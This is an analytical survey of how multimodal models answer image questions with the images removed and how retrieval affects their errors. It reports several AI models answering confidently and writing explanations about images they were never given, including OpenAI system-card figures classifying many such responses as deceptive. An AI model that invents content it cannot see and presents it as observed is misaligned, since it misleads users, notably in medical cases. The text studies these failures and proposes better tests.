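Four models tested on six benchmarks kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Even on MMMU-Pro, whose developers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images.

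The score measures how much the text reveals about the answers, and it is only weak evidence of how readily a model invents things. The prompts for most of these benchmarks told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so declining to answer would have broken the instructions.

The ratio also includes lucky guesses. If a model gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right with images, coin tosses without them would already give it a mirage score of 62.5%. VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions, which may be part of the reason why medical tests had the highest mirage scores. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a ratio that removes the effect of chance:

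corrected retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five answer options, shows the difference. The first two columns below are Asadi and colleagues' results, and the last assumes a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
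| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points when they were added. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. These results also contradict Asadi and colleagues' claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, but the claim is too strong.

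The study by Asadi and colleagues shows that a high score is weak evidence of visual understanding, but not that the understanding is absent. They say they do not claim models never use images, and Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 81% to 45% without the images. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further than this evidence when he takes the study as a sign that architects, film editors and others whose work depends on visual understanding probably won't lose their jobs until entirely new techniques arrive.

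### A chest X-ray test without X-rays

ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to X-rays it could not see. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test during its original training.

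The small model had an advantage, though, because it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to go with which wordings. A radiologist would not have had that practice. The experiment proves that the questions contain enough textual clues to produce a top score, but not that the frontier models used those clues. A fairer comparison would give the same training to a model that also receives the X-rays and measure how much the images improve its score.

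### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that a model can answer from text alone, benchmark builders often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with simply omitting the image. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If this holds generally, builders who ask for a guess will miss some of the questions they are looking for.

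Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the model works in two modes, and that when it behaves as though an image exists, it uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The comparison covers only one model. The instruction also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the change of prompt could account for some of the drop. A neutral instruction of similar length would be a useful control. In a related test, telling Gemini-3-Pro the name of the benchmark raised its accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about these datasets in training.

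### Filtering out the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to fix existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The evaluator deletes each question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with images. Optionally, the evaluator also trains a text-only model to find more questions with textual clues.

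With three models, the filter removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. Gemini-3-Pro came first on every benchmark before and after filtering, and the only change in rankings was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three. After filtering, those two models were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro, a difference of about five questions.

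The filter also deletes good questions. Suppose the text offers no clue and three models each guess independently and at random among five options. Each is right 20% of the time, so they remove 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. Ten models would remove 89%. The share of deleted questions therefore depends heavily on the number of models and doesn't measure how flawed the benchmark was.

The remaining questions are not a neutral sample either. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. This is probably because B-Clean kept only the questions where the text led the model to expect a wrong answer, so any reliance on that expectation lowers its score. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are relative, and that evaluators should not compare them with scores of models outside the original group.

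Testing a model repeatedly without images can show whether it passes a task by luck or because the question's wording gives away the answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning with 522 tasks, ran a model three times without images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. In one task, it had to say whether a rower had passed in front of another boat or behind it, and its answer changed between attempts. In another, it had to say what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and that wording makes a flood or mudslide easy to guess. Deleting all 67 tasks would mostly have removed tasks the model had passed by luck.

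### What the laboratories' own tests found

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for that model, included a missing-image test before the work on mirages appeared. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It classified 87% of the responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5 in its thinking mode. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

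The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released four months later, gives these rates for the next two versions:

| Rules for the output | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format when the format left no room to decline. OpenAI acknowledges that this is only a partial explanation, because GPT-5.2 still failed 20 points more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary user traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A falling overall rate can hide a failure that has become more common in one situation.

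Later OpenAI documents put more weight on real conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by having the new model answer recent user conversations, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Such tests reveal little about how models handle missing images if those cases are rare in the sample. Published figures can also change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% by the next day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not include the number of test items.

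### Why the figures differ

OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5 and the rate above 60% from Asadi and colleagues measure different things. OpenAI asked about charts and counted responses that a classifier labelled deceptive. Asadi and colleagues asked about 20 kinds of image, tested several models both with little or no reasoning and with more, and counted every answer that neither said the image was missing nor expressed doubt.

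Results for later models vary just as widely:

- In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in AI-generated pictures, the researchers removed the images and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose it every time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 32.1% of the time. Claude's answers matched the correct one for the missing picture in just 19.6% of cases, so its mirages would hardly have raised its score.
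- In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 spatial questions without images but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other open models never declined.

GPT-5.2's mirage rate depended heavily on whether the prompt gave it room to decline, and Gemma-4-31B's depended heavily on the type of question. A single mirage rate therefore means little without the prompt and questions used to measure it.

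The "no image" condition can also differ between models. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave only the question to models that accept text alone, and added a plain grey picture for models that require one. The researchers could no longer access the version of one Gemini model that they had tested with images, so they compared its old results with those of a newer model without images. That comparison mixes the effect of the image with the difference between the models.

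A wrong image is harder for a model to notice than a missing one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method tested on 10 base models. The method reduced mirages on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18% and eliminated them on blank images, but it also caused some needless refusals on valid ones. The remaining errors came from wrong images of the right type, so a model could pass every missing-image test and still describe another patient's scan.

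A missing-image test also doesn't show which answers ignored the image when there was one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, and uses the result as a proxy for whether the model ignored the image, which can't be observed directly. The proxy is imperfect because a model can use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it. According to the paper's abstract, simple classifiers could predict the proxy label from the internal activations of two open models. The abstract also argues that mirage is two separate failures.

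### What a trustworthy test would require

An evaluator could ask "Is there fluid around the left lung?" with an X-ray that shows fluid, with a similar one that does not, and with no X-ray. The model would get credit only if it answered "yes", then "no", and then pointed out that the image was missing. The wording is the same each time, so a model that relies on text alone has no basis for giving different answers to the two X-rays. *Same Reward, Different Skills* scores pairs in a similar way on one of its tasks, and neither model it examined got any pair right without images.

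The output format has to let the model decline to answer, and the evaluator should report wrong answers separately from refusals. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of 1,116 scientific questions, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 30.6%, but it counts 500 refusals as errors. The model answered more than half of the remaining questions correctly. AA-Omniscience, a text-based test of factual knowledge, avoids this problem by penalising wrong answers but not refusals.

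Each question needs several attempts and a correction for chance. People should check the labels and a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts, because a judge that misses polite expressions of doubt would inflate the mirage rate. With 10 questions per category, as in Phantom-0, one verdict changes a category's rate by 10 percentage points.

Keeping the questions secret is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the others. Asadi and colleagues want private or regularly renewed questions, because public ones eventually end up in developers' training data. But outsiders cannot check a private test, and OpenAI's internal hallucination test for Astra drew criticism for that reason. An independent evaluator could keep the questions private and publish everything else: the prompts, the model versions and reasoning settings, the number of questions, the judge's error rate and a few retired examples.

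## How does retrieval supply evidence for a multimodal answer?

Retrieval can give a model facts that it never learned, or that it learned but cannot recall from a picture. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method retrieval-augmented generation in a 2020 paper on a system that searched Wikipedia passages to answer text questions. Two systems extended it to pictures in 2023. REVEAL, by Ziniu Hu and colleagues, learned during pre-training to search a store of images, text and facts. A model by Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues could retrieve and generate both text and images. Many current systems are search agents, which decide when to search and what to look for.

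### Finding the right article

Suppose the user uploads the photograph of the Louvre pyramid and asks, "When did this open?" The store holds Wikipedia articles, each with a picture. An encoder has already turned every picture into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar images. The same encoder now converts the user's photograph, and the program compares the result q with each stored vector d by cosine similarity:

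cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

Here q · d is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning. A simplified embedding might have only three, for glass, pyramid shape and a surrounding palace. The user's close-up is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The picture in the Louvre article shows the whole courtyard and is (1, 2, 2), also of length 3, so the similarity is 8/9 = 0.89. The picture of the Muttart Conservatory, a group of glass pyramids in Edmonton, Canada, is (2, 2, 0). Its similarity is 8 / (3 × 2.83) = 0.94, so it ranks first. A model that relied on the Muttart article would answer "1976", the date for the Edmonton building, and could cite a real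 source for it.

Comparing photographs in this way often confuses subjects that look alike. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Ground Then Rank* on E-VQA, a set of questions about species and landmarks that Wikipedia can answer. The right article came first for 13.4% of the questions and was among the top 20 for 48.8%. Later steps that reorder those 20 candidates cannot recover an article that is missing from them.

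One remedy is to train the encoder to recognise the same thing from different angles. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Similarity*, describe a search in which a photograph of a white-necked raven returned the right species fifth, behind other birds. They asked a multimodal model whether each photograph and its closest lookalikes showed the same entity, and used the probability of "yes" as a training target for a new encoder. On E-VQA, the new encoder put the right article first for 24.7% of questions, compared with 13.3% for the standard one. The share of questions with the right article in the top 20 rose less, from 48.8% to 55.0%, so the training did more to reorder the candidates than to find missing ones. The training data included questions from the same benchmarks, which may have helped.

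### Re-ranking the candidates

A re-ranker can examine 20 candidates more closely than the first search could examine the whole store. Ma and colleagues show a multimodal model the photograph, the candidates' names and their similarity scores, and ask it to pick the likeliest few. A text re-ranker then rates how relevant each section of those articles is to the question. The final score of a section is

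score = a × identification + b × image similarity + c × text relevance.

For E-VQA, the weights a and b are 0.5 and c is 1. The table applies these weights to the best section of each article in the Louvre example, with invented values for identification and text relevance.

| Article | Image similarity | Identification | Text relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muttart Conservatory | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.42 |
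| Louvre Pyramid | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.74 |
| Great Pyramid of Giza | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

The Louvre now ranks first because the model recognised its name. Ma and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. On a subset of E-VQA, GPT-5.2 identified the right entity for 23.4% of questions unaided and for 58.0% when choosing from a list. The subset appears to contain only questions for which the first search found the right article. If the right name is missing from the list, the same step could make a lookalike seem confirmed.

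The system also has to find the right passage. For a picture of a walleye and the question "What does this fish eat?", an earlier system called EchoSight found the right article but chose the section on walleye as food for people, which mentions minnows only as bait. Ma and colleagues' system chose a section that describes what walleye eat at each age.

Similarity is an equally poor guide to usefulness when the evidence is an image. In an example from Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the top-ranked picture shows a dog with its tongue out, like the dog in the question, but of a different breed. They define the usefulness of a piece of evidence e for a question x by how much it changes the model's probabilities for the answer Y:

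usefulness(e) = KL( P(Y | e, x) ‖ P(Y | x) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Calculating this over every possible answer is impractical. Instead, they ask a small model whether the evidence is helpful and rank the images by its score for "True".

This definition does not distinguish helpful evidence from misleading evidence. The Edmonton article would count as useful because it would also change the model's answer. Luo and colleagues prove that their shortcut gives the same ranking as the full definition, but only if none of the candidates is harmful, an assumption that fails when a lookalike is among them.

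After ranking the passages, the program adds the best one and its source to the prompt, along with the photograph and the question. The model can then answer "1989" and cite the Louvre article. The citation lets a reader check the date but not whether the article is about the building in the photograph. Showing the article's picture beside the photograph would let the reader check both.

### What the search compares

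Search systems differ in which parts of the question they compare with which parts of the stored material. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MG²-RAG*, tested several combinations on 100,000 Wikipedia articles. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the right evidence ranked first. The last row is their own system, which searches a graph, and the other rows use EVA-CLIP-8B, a widely used encoder. InfoSeek is another set of questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

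| Comparison | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Question with article text | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph with article pictures | 30.0 | 47.2 |
| Photograph with article text | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| Photograph and question with a graph | 44.9 | 59.6 |

A question such as "When did this open?" is almost useless as a search query on its own, because it doesn't name what is in the photograph. Identifying the entity first and then searching text solves this, and suits dates, names and other facts that people write down. *WikiSeeker* (2026) rewrites the question before searching and uses separate encoders for the photograph and the rewritten text.

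Searching by image is well suited to identifying what is pictured and to finding details that are easier to see than to describe, such as a bird's markings. The size of the store affects how well image search works. The same encoder ranked the right article first for 30.0% of E-VQA questions here but for only 13.4% in Ma and colleagues' experiment, probably because their store was much larger and held more lookalikes.

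A third option is to treat whole document pages as images. The encoder turns an image of each page into one or more vectors, and the model receives the matching page as an image. This preserves tables, charts and layout that text extraction can scramble, so it suits scanned reports and manuals. But the model can still misread the page, such as a figure in a table, and introduce a new hallucination even though the source is genuine.

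### Searching a graph

A question may need facts from several places. If the user asks what else the architect of the pyramid designed, one passage may name I. M. Pei and another may list Pei's buildings. A graph can link the two. MG²-RAG builds one in three steps:

- A language-analysis program finds the named entities in each passage and the grammatical links between them.
- An image-segmentation model looks for each entity in the pictures that accompany the passage and marks the matching regions.
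- The system joins each entity and its regions into a single node, then links the node to the passage, to the full picture and to related entities.

To search the graph, the system compares the photograph and the question with every passage, sentence, picture and region. These similarities give each node a starting score, and the scores then spread along the links:

new scores = a × (scores passed along the links) + (1 − a) × (starting scores).

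The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how far relevance can spread. The system repeats the update until the scores settle, then gives the highest-scoring passages to the model. A region that resembles the pyramid can therefore raise the score of a passage about Pei, even if that passage has no picture of the pyramid.

Earlier graph systems used a large model to extract the links and often converted pictures into text, which loses visual detail. By avoiding both, Dai and colleagues built their graphs 43 times faster on average than the best earlier method. A graph of 100,000 articles still took 63 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 2 million articles supplied with E-VQA would take more than seven weeks.

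The graph improves retrieval only slightly for that effort. It put the right evidence first for 44.9% of E-VQA questions, compared with 42.0% when the photograph was matched directly against the article text. Dai and colleagues argue that spreading the scores is crucial, because without it the rate fell from 57.8% to 25.5% on a smaller store of 5,000 articles. But 25.5% is lower than the 42.0% that direct comparison achieved on a store 20 times larger, so some of the benefit of spreading scores may come from repairing a weak starting score. Testing direct comparison on the same 5,000 articles would show how much the graph adds.

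### Letting the model decide when to search

A fixed pipeline searches even when the model could answer correctly without searching. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to decide when to search. A correct answer earned less reward if the model had searched for it. The image search returns the titles and thumbnails of five matching web pages, which help the model identify what the photograph shows. The model then writes its own query for a text search, and another model summarises the pages found.

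The trained model used 67% of the searches it was allowed and answered 54.6% of questions correctly across five tests. The original model, made to use all of its searches, got 51.6%. When Wu and colleagues removed either the lower reward or the training set's mix of questions that did and didn't need a search, the model ended up searching almost every time. The summaries are a weak point for citations, since a link to a web page supports the answer only if the summary is faithful to the page.

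Newer agents can also look for pictures partway through a search. If the user asks whether the fountains were running on the day the pyramid opened, a press photograph may show it even if no article mentions it. In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to choose among searching for text, searching for images by description, and searching with a cropped region of an image. The agent can also open the pages it finds. Removing image search by description lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points on VisBrowse, a test that requires finding new images, but by only 1.6 points on MMSearch, which relies mostly on text search.

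Without any tools, the trained agent averaged 14.4% on four tests and the original model 14.0%. With tools, the trained agent averaged 49.4% and the original model 27.7%. The training taught the agent to search and to use what it found, but added almost no knowledge that it could use without tools. About half of the trained agent's searches for pictures by description still repeated an earlier one.

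A single search may be enough to identify a famous landmark. The agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026) can submit the photograph to Google Lens, which identifies landmarks and finds similar pictures. Some systems also check the results. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether image search results would help or mislead the model.

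### Looking again at the photograph

The missing evidence may already be in the user's photograph. The agent in *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) can therefore zoom in on a small region to retrieve evidence from the image itself, as well as search the web.

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical zoom tool, in which the model gives the corners of a box on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the tool returns that part of the image as a new picture. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and a sign in it spans 700 to 750 on the horizontal scale and 400 to 450 on the vertical, or 200 by 150 pixels. If the encoder shrinks the whole photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, the sign is about 17 pixels across, little more than one 14-pixel patch. If the tool crops the sign and enlarges it to 336 by 336 pixels, the sign fills all 576 patches.

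Users may not know that their photograph was too small for the model to read. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports that a model may not receive all the detail in an image, even when the user sends it in full, and that some models then give confident wrong answers. In *ZoomGain* (2026), adding an enlarged view of the right region to the full image raised the accuracy of four models by 44 to 48 percentage points on questions about small details. The researchers supplied the region, so these figures show what a model could gain if it always zoomed in on the right place.

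In practice, the model has to find the relevant part of the image itself. According to InfoQ (2026), Google reported that Gemini 3 Flash improved by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks when it could write code to crop and enlarge images. The smaller gain is unsurprising, since many benchmark questions do not depend on tiny details. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores the region the model looks at separately from its answer, because a model can look at an irrelevant part of the image and still answer correctly.

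Researchers disagree about why zooming helps. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) describes an earlier study that credits the removal of the background, because hiding the background raised accuracy and enlarging the whole image did not. Other studies reported gains from feeding the model the region's original vectors a second time, which suggests that those vectors already contained the evidence and the model had failed to use it. But in the 2026 paper's own tests, this reuse alone explained the fewest cases. If the original vectors do contain the detail, the model can reuse them and avoid the computation needed to encode a new image.

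### Which errors retrieval can fix

Retrieval from an outside store can in principle correct wrong names and supply facts that the model lacks or that have changed since its training. This works only if the store contains the right entry, the search ranks it above any lookalikes, and the model uses it.

Retrieval from an outside store cannot correct a model's misreading of a photograph, such as identifying a woman who is not there. Zooming in may correct the error if the camera captured enough detail, but enlarging a blurred face does not recover missing detail.

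## When does retrieved evidence reduce errors, and when does it add them?

Retrieval reduces errors when a model lacks a fact and the search finds it. It adds errors when the search returns something misleading and the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Most papers report only the difference in overall accuracy, so a gain of three points may mean three errors corrected per hundred questions and none introduced, or ten corrected and seven introduced.

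### The same models with and without a search

Du and colleagues tested three open models with reverse image search. For each question, they searched Google with the picture and gave the model a screenshot of the results as a second picture. The prompts contained worked examples whether or not the model received a screenshot. Besides InfoSeek and E-VQA, they used OK-VQA, whose questions rely more on common sense and general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the search.

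| Model | InfoSeek | E-VQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.9 → 23.3 | 14.1 → 19.8 | 58.5 → 62.2 |
| Idefics2-8B | 14.2 → 17.2 | 12.7 → 14.1 | 58.7 → 56.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 8.5 → 17.5 | 6.3 → 12.5 | 46.0 → 56.6 |

The search helped in eight of the nine comparisons, but every model answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly on both InfoSeek and E-VQA. A page of search results may help a model name a bird without containing the fact the question asks for. Some of the gains also depend on the baseline. Without the search, Idefics3 did better on E-VQA when it wasn't given the worked examples, scoring 11.9%, and the search raised its accuracy only 0.6 points above that score.

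### Failing to find the passage and failing to use it

Thomas Mensink and colleagues, who built E-VQA, measured in 2023 how much a perfect search would help. On questions that a single article can answer, a system that always received the right passage answered 87.0% correctly, a prototype that had to search for the passage answered 48.8%, and PaLI, a vision-language model without retrieval, answered 13.0%. Apart from any mistakes in the answer key, the errors that remained when the system was given the right passage were failures to use it. Most of the prototype's additional errors came from failing to find the passage.

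A simple formula combines the two failures. Let f be the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, u the model's accuracy when it does, and m the accuracy when it supplies a wrong one:

accuracy with retrieval = f × u + (1 − f) × m.

Suppose the model's accuracy without retrieval is n, and the questions on which the search fails are no harder than the rest. Retrieval then helps only if

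f > (n − m) / (u − m).

A weak model might answer 40% of questions correctly unaided, 85% with the right passage and 20% with a wrong one. Retrieval would then help only if the search found the right passage for more than 0.20 / 0.65 = 31% of questions. For a stronger model that scores 70%, 90% and 50% under the same conditions, the threshold is 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%. A search that succeeds 40% of the time would therefore help the weak model and harm the stronger one. The plain image search that Ma and colleagues tested ranked the right E-VQA article first for only 13.4% of questions, so relying on its top result would harm both models.

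### Evidence that looks right

An irrelevant passage often names a different subject, so the model may notice the mismatch, but a picture of a similar plant looks like confirmation. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model asked to name the family of a plant in a photograph correctly answered Lamiaceae, the mint family, without retrieval. After an image search returned pictures of horehound, the model changed its answer to "the horehound family", mistaking the plant's name for the name of its family. Horehound is also in the mint family, so its encyclopedia entry would have given the right answer even though the search had returned the wrong plant.

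Retrieval can hurt performance even when good evidence is available. Luo and colleagues had several image rankers choose from a fixed pool of relevant images and distractors. They tested five models on MRAG-Bench, which has 1,353 questions with pictures, using images chosen by CLIP-B, a small similarity ranker. Four of the models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than they did with no extra images. On Visual-RAG, which has 374 questions without pictures, images chosen by the same ranker raised all five models' scores by 0.8 to 13.4 points.

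This is probably because the text-only questions give the model no visual evidence, so even a mediocre picture can help. When the question already includes a photograph, a similar picture may add little and can mislead. The losses are small, at most 26 questions, and a better ranker can reverse them. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.4% on MRAG-Bench without extra images, 57.8% with images chosen by CLIP-B, and 61.4% with images chosen by SigLIP 2 So400m, a larger ranker.

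### Ranking by usefulness

Similarity ranking compares pictures with the question, whereas Luo and colleagues define a picture's usefulness by how far it shifts the model's answer probabilities, which can favour misleading evidence. Suppose a model considers two dog breeds equally likely. A helpful picture raises the probability of the right breed to 80%, so its usefulness is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19.

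A lookalike that lowers the probability of the right breed to 10% scores

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.37

and would rank first. The small model that ranks the pictures in practice can reject the lookalike, but only if it can tell the two breeds apart.

The small model also reduces computation. Ranking ten pictures with the main model and then answering would take eleven runs of that model, while the proposed method takes ten runs of the small model and one of the main model. Luo and colleagues report that the method consistently beat existing retrieval methods on both benchmarks. However, it always passes the top-ranked pictures to the main model, so it cannot reject all the candidates.

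### How MMA-RAG decides whether to trust a search

MMA-RAG, the system that Du and colleagues propose, does make that decision. It runs the model once with the screenshot of search results and once without. From each run it takes two vectors of internal activations, one from the last step of writing the answer and one that averages the image patches at a chosen middle layer. A small neural network reads all four vectors and predicts one of four outcomes:

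- Both answers are wrong.
- Only the answer with the screenshot is right.
- Only the answer without it is right.
- Both answers are right.

Du and colleagues trained this classifier on 1,000 to 3,740 questions from each benchmark and tried two rules for using its predictions. The cautious rule uses the screenshot only if the classifier predicts that the screenshot will correct a wrong answer. The permissive rule uses the screenshot unless the classifier predicts that it will make a right answer wrong. The cautious rule worked better on OK-VQA and the permissive one on InfoSeek and E-VQA, so a developer needs to know roughly what users will ask to choose between them.

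Compared with always searching, MMA-RAG raised Idefics2's accuracy by 3.1 points on InfoSeek and 3.4 on OK-VQA. Always searching had lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, but with MMA-RAG the model answered 60.1% of questions correctly, compared with 58.7% without any search. In the other seven comparisons, MMA-RAG gained between 0.1 and 1.7 points over always searching. The smallest of these gains is about three of the 3,345 questions in the E-VQA test. Du and colleagues suggest that searching rarely did harm where the gains were small, so the classifier had little harm to prevent.

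They stress the value of combining visual and textual activations, but the textual ones improved scores more. Idefics2 lost 2.4 points on InfoSeek and 1.5 on OK-VQA without the textual activations, compared with 1.0 and 0.2 without the visual ones.

A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be true and use that to decide whether to retrieve. In all nine comparisons, this did worse than always searching, so a model's stated doubt is a poor trigger for retrieval, at least in these small models. MMA-RAG prevents some bad evidence from reaching the answer, but it saves no searches because its classifier needs the search results before it can judge them.

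### How MODE-RAG diagnoses bad evidence

Wei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MODE-RAG*, address misleading text in questions about videos. Their system first estimates the risk of a hallucination, partly from the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For token scores s, weights q that add up to one, and a constant T, it calculates

F = Σ qⱼ × (−sⱼ + T × log qⱼ).

This quantity, the variational free energy F, is lower when the tokens with the most weight have high scores. Wei and colleagues treat a high F as a sign of uncertainty. But adding 5 to every raw score lowers F by 5 without changing the probability of any token, so F depends on more than uncertainty.

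If F is below a threshold, the system answers normally. Above it, five components take over:

1. The first lists facts visible in the video, such as "the person is stationary".
2. The second puts these facts into a fixed format.
3. The third discards retrieved passages that conflict with them.
4. The fourth searches for a chain of causes and events consistent with the facts.
5. The fifth writes the answer and lowers the scores of words associated with the suspected hallucination.

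A final check can send the answer back for more work or report that the evidence is insufficient.

Wei and colleagues tested the system by having another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write questions about 1,000 videos, along with passages that each contained one of seven kinds of flaw. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the answers out of 10, half for staying faithful to the video and half for extracting complete information despite the misleading text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 4.40 alone and 5.45 with MODE-RAG. They also tested three earlier methods adapted to video: Self-RAG, in which a model criticises its evidence; Woodpecker, which checks a draft against the video; and SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers.

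| Flaw in the retrieved text | Model alone | MODE-RAG | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | 2.74 | 3.82 | 4.01 (Self-RAG) |
| Invented causes | 3.70 | 4.52 | 5.24 (Woodpecker) |
| Too little information | 3.93 | 5.22 | 5.89 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Misleading majority of passages | 5.41 | 6.83 | 6.35 (Self-RAG) |
| Redundant metadata | 5.10 | 6.16 | 5.86 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Unrelated topic | 5.27 | 6.24 | 6.03 (Self-RAG) |
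| Different scene | 4.80 | 5.45 | 5.63 (Self-RAG) |

MODE-RAG has the best average, but it comes first for only three of the seven flaws. It gains 1.48 points with passages from an unrelated domain but only 0.60 with relevant passages that are slightly wrong, which are closer to the problem of lookalikes. The average time per question rose from 18.5 to 26.2 seconds.

The test favours the system in one respect, because Wei and colleagues chose the 500 videos with the highest values of F and the 500 with the lowest, and the system uses F to decide when to intervene. They report no results with only sound passages or with no passages. The experiment therefore measures how well the system resists bad evidence, but not whether it discards good evidence or whether retrieval was worthwhile.

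### When memory, image and text disagree

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the video shows a person in a quiet, snowy forest, and the question is what equipment the person is using. The retrieved passages are about competitive winter sports and avalanches. Without MODE-RAG, the model's answer described the person performing a backflip, attempting a "triple cork 1440 spin" and outrunning an avalanche. With MODE-RAG, the answer was safer but did not name the equipment. It stated that the person seemed to be preparing for winter sports and that there was too little information about the background of the event.

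The system should use the video to determine what the person is doing, but a rule that always puts the image first would be too crude, because names, dates and places often have to come from text. In another example, three passages described water sports and a fourth placed the scene in the Swiss Alps. MODE-RAG discarded the passages about water sports and kept the location, which the footage alone might not reveal.

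Conflicts between memory and retrieved text are harder to resolve. Suppose a model is given a photograph of the Louvre pyramid. Its memory gives 1989 as the opening year, but a search returns an article that gives 1976. The article might correct an error in the model's memory, or it might be about the Muttart Conservatory in Edmonton. The system has to establish that the article and the photograph concern the same building before it compares the dates. Trusting memory would have kept the right answer in the horehound case, but it would preserve an outdated answer for a fact that changed after training, such as the current director of a museum.

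### A real source that does not support the claim

Search has few errors left to fix on well-documented topics. On FActScore, a test in which models write short biographies, GPT-5 in thinking mode has an error rate of 3.7% without browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Error rates are much higher on *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a harder test. It uses only text, but it checks whether cited sources support the answers, which matters equally for answers about photographs.

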